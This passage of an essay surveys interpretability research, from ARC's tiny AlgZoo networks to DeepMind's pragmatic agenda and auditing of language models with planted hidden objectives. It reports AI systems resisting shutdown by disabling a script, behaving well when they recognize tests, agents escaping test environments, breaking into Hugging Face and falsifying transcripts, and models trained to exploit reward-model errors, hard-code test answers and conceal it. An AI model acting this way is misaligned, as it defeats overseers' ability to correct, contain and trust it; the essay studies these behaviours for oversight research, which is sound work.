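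One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the right mark, single or double. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes the two kinds of mark, and an attention head passes this information to the position where the model predicts the closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high enough average indicates a list inside a list. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested long lists, and both the model and ordinary transformers of similar ability failed in this way. This is a good example of what Gao hopes for, because an explanation of one network predicted a mistake in others that nobody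 had designed to be interpretable.

The method has serious limits, however. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. The researchers have not yet been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match frontier models.

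### AlgZoo and a stricter test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, asks for much more than a plausible circuit. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. It failed to understand the next one it worked on seriously, which has 432. ARC argues that ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Jacob Hilton, who led the CoinRun study, is one of the researchers involved.

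ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and keep a short list of activations, h, as a memory:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ), and after the last number, scores = C hₙ

Here xₜ is the current number, A, b and C contain the parameters, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d neurons and n numbers has d² + d + nd parameters, so 16 neurons and ten numbers give 256 + 16 + 160 = 432.

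In the smallest case, the network has two neurons and reads two numbers, and ARC wrote a version by hand that always picks the second-largest. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 5. After the first number, neuron one holds 3 and neuron two holds 0. At the second step, neuron one subtracts its old value from the new number and holds 5 − 3 = 2. Neuron two computes the reverse, 3 − 5, which ReLU turns into 0. The first position's score is neuron one minus neuron two, or 2, and the second position's score is −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which holds 3, the second-largest of the two numbers.

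Training finds nearly the same solution, but with slightly uneven weights. ARC tests whether a researcher can deduce from those weights how often the network is right. The obvious alternative is to run the network on many random sequences and count the correct answers. If the true accuracy is p, the average squared error of an estimate from N sequences is p(1 − p)/N. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate from 10,000 sequences is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points. A "mechanistic" estimate must be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, without relying on examples. ARC judges the method by its average error over many versions of a network, since a single estimate could be close by luck.

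This is a reasonable test of understanding, because someone who knows why a network succeeds should be able to work out how often it does. It is also useful in practice. AIcrowd, a company that runs AI contests, points out on its page for a contest with ARC that sampling takes too much computation when a dangerous behaviour is rare, and that a capable system may detect when testers are trying to elicit it. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice, can always do at least as well as sampling. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hilton presents this as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

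| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

For the 10-parameter network, ARC divided the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. Within each region, the difference between the two scores is a weighted difference of the inputs. In four regions the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two the weights have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

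ARC also has a stricter standard, called surprise accounting. ARC counts, in bits, the facts that must be checked for an explanation and could have turned out otherwise, then adds whatever surprise remains in the network's performance. The explanation is complete if the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training did. For the 10-parameter network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in the four easy regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training had to do.

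Checking every region is hopeless for longer sequences, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights and roughly matched sampling. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for meaningful neurons instead and found some. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Others track the largest number with one recent position left out. Such features are useful because the answer is the second-largest number, which is the largest that remains when the maximum is left out. ARC's own network, built from ten features of this kind, was 99% accurate.

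But ARC's version has 22 neurons, while the trained network has 16, most of which match nothing in ARC's design. Eleven of the 16 are outside the part that ARC untangled, and most of those have dense connections. The explanation is also approximate, and its errors grow as it covers more complicated neurons. It would be good progress by the standards of the CoinRun study, but nobody could deduce the 95.3% figure from it. ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling on this network a major breakthrough, and has made producing one a public challenge.

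### Attempts since January 2026

Two readers worked on the 432-parameter network and reported their progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. The first found that a simple formula fitted four of the neurons very well. The formula is based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. This reader had not yet examined ten other neurons, or how the network tracks the position it has to output.

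The second reader, Martin Keane, went further and found that the network was always right if he set every number except the largest two to zero, and that removing almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy. In his account, the activations follow a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and the angle on the spiral encodes the position. A smaller correction indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Another commenter asked whether he could use this to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights. Keane answered that he was getting close, but he then posted more analysis of the network's dynamics rather than an estimate.

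ARC's success since then has been with a different kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), its researchers estimated the average output of simple layered networks with random, untrained weights, without running them. For wide networks, the estimates were more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls this an early step. The work doesn't address the difficulty that AlgZoo poses, because an untrained network has no learned algorithm to explain.

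ARC then started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve on its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. In the first phase, running the network on random inputs and averaging was still "the actual frontier", according to the blogger jamesrahenry in *Predicting a network without running*. skye_nygaard's entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), used a carefully chosen set of inputs instead of random ones, with a reported score 4.2 times better than the plain sampling reference. But the inputs were the same for every network, so the improvement did not come from understanding any of them.

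At the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described the AlgZoo models as uninterpreted and "remarkably challenging". This is a serious problem for the argument from completeness, which appealed because a full explanation of a small network seemed achievable. By ARC's standard, researchers have so far fully explained only networks of up to about 32 parameters.

### Is full understanding possible at all?

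A commenter on Gao's essay objected that full understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all. Gao might reply that a person only has to answer one question at a time, with no time limit. The commenter answered that this person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes the answer wrong, which again means accounting for everything.

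The remaining option is a good but incomplete explanation. The commenter had become less hopeful about this too, partly because of self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* describes how later parts of a language model compensate when researchers remove an earlier part, by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshoots. A researcher who removes a component to see what it does can therefore badly misjudge its importance. The commenter also wondered why the work should be called ambitious rather than pragmatic if incomplete explanations are acceptable, but still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

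Gao had already conceded in the essay that full understanding might be impossible, but argued that the potential benefits justified the attempt. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods tend to find a warning signal inside a model and then select or train models against it, which rewards models that hide the signal. Deeper understanding, in this commenter's view, would let developers correct the cause of the problem and might be harder to evade. The commenter thought such understanding could still come in time, because AI may automate much of the work and because research that looks very limited now might prove useful in ten years. A third commenter wanted to start again with one-layer models, understand them fully, and only then go on to two layers and four.

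These replies explain why the goal would be worth reaching more than they show that anyone can reach it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) answers a similar doubt more directly. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up. ARC avoids part of the objection by leaving human understanding out of its definition. It wants an algorithm that produces the estimate, whether or not a person can follow it, and admits that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

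The objection partly supports starting small, since a maze or a row of ten numbers contains very little detail about the world for a network to learn. But ARC has failed to understand the 432-parameter network, even though its task can be described in one sentence, so there must be other obstacles.

### Peas and mice

*The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* (2026) is an essay responding to a complaint its author often hears about work on small networks, that there is no proof it applies to large language models. The essay recalls Judah Folkman, who discovered drugs that cured cancer in mice by stopping the growth of blood vessels. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, he said only that doctors could probably cure a mouse. Treatments based on the idea later reached millions of patients. The essay also cites Gregor Mendel, who worked out rules of heredity from peas because he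 could isolate their traits, cross the plants and count the results.

On this view, the field should start with simple networks that compute something already known, such as a logical formula. Researchers can then check whether a network has found the formula's natural structure or a shortcut, and whether separate training runs produce the same mechanism. The essay accepts that some mechanisms appear only in large models. It proposes understanding the small ones first and then asking which principles still hold in larger ones.

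LessWrong, a discussion site, automatically rejected the essay under its rule against text that a language model wrote or edited. The essay is therefore weak evidence of what researchers think, but its argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. The argument's weakness is its analogy between small agents and laboratory mice. Mice are useful in medicine because they share much of their biology with people, yet many treatments that work in mice fail in patients, a point made in the essay itself. A maze agent and a language model share a training method and some mathematics, and nobody can tell in advance whether that is enough for findings about one to apply to the other.

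### What is special about agents

Neither Gao's argument nor the one about peas and mice gives a reason to prefer agents. A small transformer that writes Python fits both arguments at least as well, and its design is closer to that of a frontier language model. AlgZoo's networks are not agents either, because they earn no rewards and their outputs do not affect their later inputs. A complete explanation of one would therefore reveal nothing about goals or plans.

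The reasons that favour agents are resemblance and, above all, Nanda's questions. Games also make those questions easier to answer, because the experimenter knows the reward and can often compute the best move. It is rarely as clear what a language model is trying to do.

The maze agent has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the network ARC could not fully explain, so its defenders cannot promise a complete explanation by ARC's standard. Some smaller agents might allow a more complete explanation. Nanda pointed to tiny networks that had learned to pursue the wrong goal in two grid games, Tree Gridworld and Monster Gridworld. For larger agents, researchers have to accept a less complete result, such as an intervention that changes the agent's target.

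## The case for frontier language models

If researchers can't completely explain even a network with 432 parameters, they could look instead for partial explanations that help with the models people already worry about. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, takes roughly this position. Nanda had described a similar outlook to the interviewer Rob Wiblin that July. He said that nobody can know everything a model is thinking, but that picking up 90% of its concepts 90% of the time should be enough if developers also use other safety methods.

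### Starting from a safety goal

The DeepMind team recommends that researchers start with a safety problem and then choose their methods. They should first ask what it would take for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to turn out well, where AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They then use the answer to pick a goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as keeping future models from recognizing safety tests. Researchers cannot work on this goal directly because those models do not exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, such as suppressing test recognition in a current model, and measure their progress on that.

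A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to their goal. A lie-detection benchmark fails this test if a detector could score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal.

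Much of this advice comes from the team's own experience in 2024, when it worked mainly on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the activations of a layer, h, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction that, with luck, corresponds to a concept a person can recognize. Each f is the strength of that concept on the current input, and nearly all the f's are zero. The team spent months measuring and improving how closely such sums matched the real activations. But nobody knew how close was close enough, or what a slightly closer match would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after publishing the statement, Nanda doubted that he had learned much in the first half of that year.

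The team learned more when it used the autoencoders for practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on them would hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for, but probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already had a concept in mind.

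The team also wants researchers to try simple methods first, including reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Its example is an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model from 2025. The model was solving maths problems in a command-line environment, and the researchers told it that the system would shut down before it finished them all. The environment contained the shutdown script, which the model sometimes disabled even when told to allow the shutdown.

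A model that resists shutdown to keep working on maths problems looks like it is trying to preserve itself. In one experiment, though, the model's chain of thought suggested that it had conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time. They reached this explanation without examining the model's activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer wording, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

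### Why toy models face a higher standard

The DeepMind team allows for research that starts from curiosity instead of a task. It asks these researchers to work in what it calls a robustly useful setting, one that resembles important aspects of future systems and looks worthwhile on several views of how AI could go wrong. It also asks them to set a time limit, for which the team itself aims for about two weeks, and advises against extending it more than once. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task to confirm that they have found something. The team's search through Gemini 3's training transcripts was one such project.

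The team's list of such settings leaves out toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known flaw). The team considers all of these so artificial, and so far from frontier models, that a researcher can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It doesn't rule them out, but a project on one of them needs a more convincing goal and proxy task than a project on a frontier model. The team prefers model organisms with one specific safety-relevant property to attempts to build a general stand-in for a misaligned future model.

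*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that findings about a model far from future systems are seldom useful in themselves, and mostly serve to show which methods work. The paper doesn't discuss game-playing agents, but its reasoning applies to them at least as strongly, since a maze agent lacks even a language model's architecture. A study of a maze agent would therefore have to test a method against simpler alternatives, and success would have to make people more confident of finding goals in a frontier model. Some studies could meet both conditions, but one that explained the maze network for its own sake would not.

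A model's quirks have misled researchers before, if Cammarata is right in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Researchers learned much of their craft on InceptionV1, an image classifier. One famous neuron in it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and its last layer seemed almost entirely unreadable. The field concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, and built sparse autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata blames the mess in InceptionV1 mostly on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret.

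Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers spent years drawing the wrong conclusions from an unrepresentative example, and the DeepMind team was too pessimistic about full understanding. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Anyone who shares that view has little reason to go back to small agents.

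### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The tests gave the model opportunities to misbehave, for example by using compromising emails to blackmail someone. By the DeepMind team's account, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. But Sonnet 4.5 was also much better than earlier models at recognizing tests, so the result might only mean that it behaved well when it recognized one.

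More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of work to write because the model can detect text that a language model wrote. Anthropic's interpretability researchers used a steering vector instead. In Nanda's simplified description, they took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model took the alignment tests. This made the model recognize the tests less often, and the DeepMind team puts the resulting rate of misaligned behaviour at roughly 8%.

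The case is a good argument for frontier models. Nanda points out that nobody could have done this work a year earlier, because models were not yet good enough at recognizing tests. A maze agent can't have the problem, since nothing in its training concerns evaluators. Size seems to matter even among language models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that test recognition depends more on the format of a prompt in smaller models and more on its context in larger ones. A researcher who solved the problem in a small language model might therefore have solved a different problem from the one in frontier models.

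Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, supports this story in outline but draws more cautious conclusions. Anthropic found that the model's internal recognition of tests became more salient during training and influenced some of its behaviour, even when the model did not mention it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that steering increased misaligned behaviour only "in some cases", so 8% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. Whenever Anthropic tried to suppress test recognition, the model still behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and typically better.

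The two companies also describe the model's motives differently. The DeepMind team writes that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic did not know the mechanism, and noted that the results don't require strategic deception. Recognizing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. The internal features that Anthropic had linked to tests explained only a small part of the trial-to-trial variation in whether the model mentioned the test and in whether it misbehaved.

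Test recognition probably wasn't the main reason for the model's better scores either. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model had also improved in situations that could also have come up in real use, where it could not have recognized the test.

Another possible problem is the vector itself. If v contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, subtracting it could produce bad behaviour that the model would never show by itself. The DeepMind team raises this possibility and thinks it unlikely here. Researchers can partly check what a vector picks out by trying it on prompts that they did not use to build it. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* does this by giving each prompt of T tokens a score:

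score = (h₁·v + h₂·v + … + h_T·v) / T

The score is higher when the activations point more in the direction of v. The researchers then compute how often a random test prompt scores higher than a random non-test prompt. A useless vector gives 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1. A high result confirms that v carries information about tests, but v could carry other information too.

Nanda's summary of the method also omits the role of sparse autoencoders. He told his audience that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless here and that a subtraction on a single pair of prompts had worked. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered with features from sparse autoencoders as well as with contrasting prompts. Anthropic had also found with the autoencoders that features related to tests became more active as training went on. The autoencoders came out of the ambitious programme and helped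 Anthropic notice the problem, although the DeepMind team says that they steered no better than the simple subtraction.

The audit showed that Anthropic's tests had partly stopped measuring what they were meant to, which is valuable to know before a release. It did not show how the model would behave in the real world. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended that developers make such audits a standard part of pre-release safety evaluations.

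### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. Its main aim had been a complete account of how a model's interpretable components together produce its behaviour, which had proved difficult. By December 2026, Lindsey wrote, the team was prioritizing research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and generalize.

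The DeepMind team advises reading the chain of thought first, a simple method that worked on Gemini, but one of Lindsey's reasons for studying frontier models is that this method may catch less over time. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have a greater need for methods that read activations.

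Lindsey also cites the growing number of real incidents in which AI systems attacked computers they should have left alone or tried to cover up what they had done. Developers need to find out why, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time. Nanda had already argued in his talk that if a company catches a model planting a security hole in its monitoring code, people will want rigorous evidence of whether the model was malicious or merely confused before they respond.

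An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far investigators are from having such evidence. AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own writing. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found that they had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and as far as the published reports show, nobody examined its activations.

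Henry partly blames immature tools for this, and quotes the DeepMind team's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". The incident is therefore better evidence that developers need to interpret frontier models than that they are able to do so.

The most promising tools translate activations into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Leaving important information out of a description makes the activation harder to rebuild, so the descriptions should become more informative with training, and the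 researchers' measurements indicate that they did. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Research on small agents hasn't come this close to practical use.

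### Short timelines and familiar systems

The DeepMind team argues for studying frontier language models because it thinks that AGI may arrive fairly soon and that, if it does, the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. Either assumption could be wrong, which would weaken the argument considerably.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on them. Suppose a short project on a frontier model has a benefit of 1 if its results apply to the first dangerous systems, which has probability s. A long project in basic science has a larger benefit, B. It pays off only if it finishes in time, with probability q, and if its results apply, with probability t. The long project is the better choice if q × t × B is greater than s, or

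B > s / (q × t)

Someone who expects dangerous AI soon, and expects it to look familiar, might choose s = 0.8, q = 0.3 and t = 0.3. The long project would then have to be about nine times as valuable as the short one to be the better choice. Someone who expects more time and stranger systems might choose s = 0.2, q = 0.6 and t = 0.4, which makes the long project the better choice even if its benefit is slightly smaller. These numbers are invented, but reasonable people hold both sets of views.

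Gao is closer to the second view, and he argues for deep understanding partly because future AI may be very different. In the calculation's terms, he thinks s is low and t is higher. The DeepMind team replies that it is hard to guess which basic findings will transfer, and that much interpretability research does not transfer. It argues that researchers who always work on the current frontier can adapt when it changes. The team concedes that basic science looks better to someone who expects a radical change. In that case, the team would favour topics that have stayed relevant across many architectures, such as how networks represent more concepts than they have neurons.

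Amodei has made the argument from timelines more broadly. In his essay on the urgency of interpretability, he hoped that researchers could understand AI systems before those systems become overwhelmingly powerful. In another essay, published in September 2026, he argued for slowing AI development. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports Amodei's view that studying the alignment risks of 2023's models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology, because those models could not yet act as coherent agents or deceive people.

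Comparing the language models of 2023 to bacteria is much less encouraging than comparing small networks to laboratory mice, and if those models were bacteria, a maze agent would be simpler still. But the comparison also counts against the pragmatic camp. Researchers who studied the frontier models of 2023 were following the advice to work at the frontier. If their findings were out of date within three years, today's findings may not last any longer. A slowdown like the one Amodei wants would also give basic research more time to produce useful results, which would raise q.

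### Does this approach crowd out science?

One commenter on the DeepMind team's statement objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that demanding practical benefits drives people away from them. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have had even less chance if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The commenter later explained that most of the criticism was meant for other parts of AI safety research, which they considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

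Another commenter answered that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that many people don't believe safety requires a deep theory of intelligence. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people. The first commenter disagreed, arguing that deep learning took off when researchers stopped trying to understand cognition and began chasing measurable results.

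The DeepMind team had already partly conceded this objection. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team wants some of the field to continue this research, but thinks too many researchers choose it because they enjoy it. It admits that it is hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers do this work. If that is right, a few dozen could move to pragmatic work without ending ambitious reverse-engineering.

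A critic writing in 2026 raised a different problem, that pragmatic researchers will stop learning how models work. A method can improve a safety measurement without teaching anyone about the model, while a correct explanation may not improve any measurement. Methods that use activations also have to compete with methods that take less effort because they don't. The critic expects only projects that improve a measurement to survive, and gives the natural language autoencoder as an example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model could infer things that the activation does not contain. A monitor built this way could therefore report thoughts that the monitored model never had.

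The DeepMind team's best reply is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can use an explanation to predict what an intervention will do, then check the prediction. They can also hide an objective in a model and see whether colleagues find it. The team adds that Lindsey's group at Anthropic explores freely, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, and is unusually successful with this approach. So the critic is wrong that measurement has to displace understanding, though it can if researchers stop as soon as the score improves.

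Stopping there would be a mistake, as the Sonnet 4.5 audit shows. Its steering experiment could produce the same 0% and 8% for a model that behaves better in tests because they remind it of its principles and for one that hides bad intentions from its testers, yet a developer should respond to those two models very differently.

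## A third position: language models given a known flaw

Researchers studying a small agent set its reward and can move the coin or the cheese, so they can check whether an explanation is right. Nobody has this advantage with a frontier language model. If a search for bad intentions finds nothing, the model may have none, or the method may not work. Some researchers therefore train a flaw into a language model, give the model to colleagues who don't know what the flaw is, and see whether they can find it.

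### The original proposal

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic published in 2023, argued for building language models with a known flaw. The group had almost no strong evidence of the failures that worried it most, those in which an AI system tricks the people who train it. They thought this was partly because such a failure requires several abilities at once, including awareness of its own situation and deceptive reasoning. They proposed to build models that show each ability separately, and to combine the abilities later.

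In one of their examples, developers tell a model that the person rating its answers likes short ones and knows no Spanish, then train it to get high ratings from that person. When they later ask it for a Spanish translation, a model that has learned to please the rater might write one that is short and wrong.

Such demonstrations vary in realism. Researchers who have to steer a model heavily towards bad behaviour have shown only that the behaviour is possible, but if it appears while developers are trying to prevent it, they learn something about how likely it is. Hubinger's group hoped to use the amount of artificial steering a failure took to estimate how far away it was.

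The group also wanted to test safety techniques on models that certainly had the problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported that some language models kept their planted deception through ordinary safety training. If the training had removed it from every model, that would have been evidence against the danger.

One commenter on the proposal wanted to search a model known to be misaligned for the circuits that cause the misalignment, to learn what to look for in other models. Another doubted that these experiments could show how much a model "wants to" do something rather than being forced to by its training.

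### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, describes the experiment closest to what the first commenter wanted. They deliberately trained a language model to please reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train an assistant. The predictions contain systematic errors, which an assistant can learn to exploit.

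The researchers first trained a language model on synthetic documents about 52 such errors. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to answers that include chocolate in recipes, use needless decimal places or end by recommending a film. The researchers then used example responses and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit most of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. They left five errors out of this second stage, but the model exploited those too, even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. It had apparently learned something closer to a general goal than to a list of habits.

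Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and unusual prompts, including some that made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

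This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. The training data also included documents that spelled out the flaw, and the sparse autoencoder had learned from them too. Developers would not normally have such documents for a flaw they never intended.

People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic used AI agents instead. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. Bricken's team had developed the agents on this game, so the rates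 may overstate the agents' ability.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Two prompting methods had sometimes made the original model reveal something about the reward-model errors. Asking it to continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant worked in 11.4% of samples, and making it write the user's message worked in 1.2%. Both methods almost never worked on the replication once its concealment training was complete.

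An off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents, was more promising. One of its features activated where the model exploited an error, whether by adding a decimal place or recommending a film, and also on the documents that described the errors. In the original Llama, though, the feature had responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The team did not run an auditing game, so it could not say whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

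### Audit benchmarks in 2026

One planted objective is too few to compare methods on. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some always flatter the user, some slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some give nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by imitating discreet answers or by a method called KTO, which also penalizes confessions.

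An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second language model wrote many varied openings of texts, and the flawed model continued them.

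Interpretability tools helped the agent much less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed model. The table averages over five such tools.

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment trained by | Success with an interpretability tool, compared with conversation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | About 34% either way |
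| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

A tool can lower the score by distracting the agent. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those. At other times the agent had good evidence but did not see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. With another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 attempts.

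The poor result for steering depended on the steering vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better honesty vector raised the agent's success rate on the document-trained models to about 83% to 91%, from 42% to 44% without steering. This about matched the best prompting tool, which had reached 87% and 83% on the same two groups. But these models were easier to audit. On the hardest group, where the flaw was planted with demonstrations and the models were trained with KTO, no tool in the original study beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

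*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) later raised doubts about the known answers. Before using 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, it tested whether they behaved as described. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven of the 13 passed. The other six may have the flaw more weakly or show it on other prompts, but an auditor who fails to find it in them has not necessarily made a mistake.

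Companies also use planted flaws to test their own procedures. In an Anthropic study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse either of two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the study tested only the easiest case.

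### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The DeepMind team's wariness of constructed models has some experimental support. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after the planting on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the flaw. For each of the first five token positions, j, they computed the average change in one layer's activations:

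δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after planting − hⱼ before planting)

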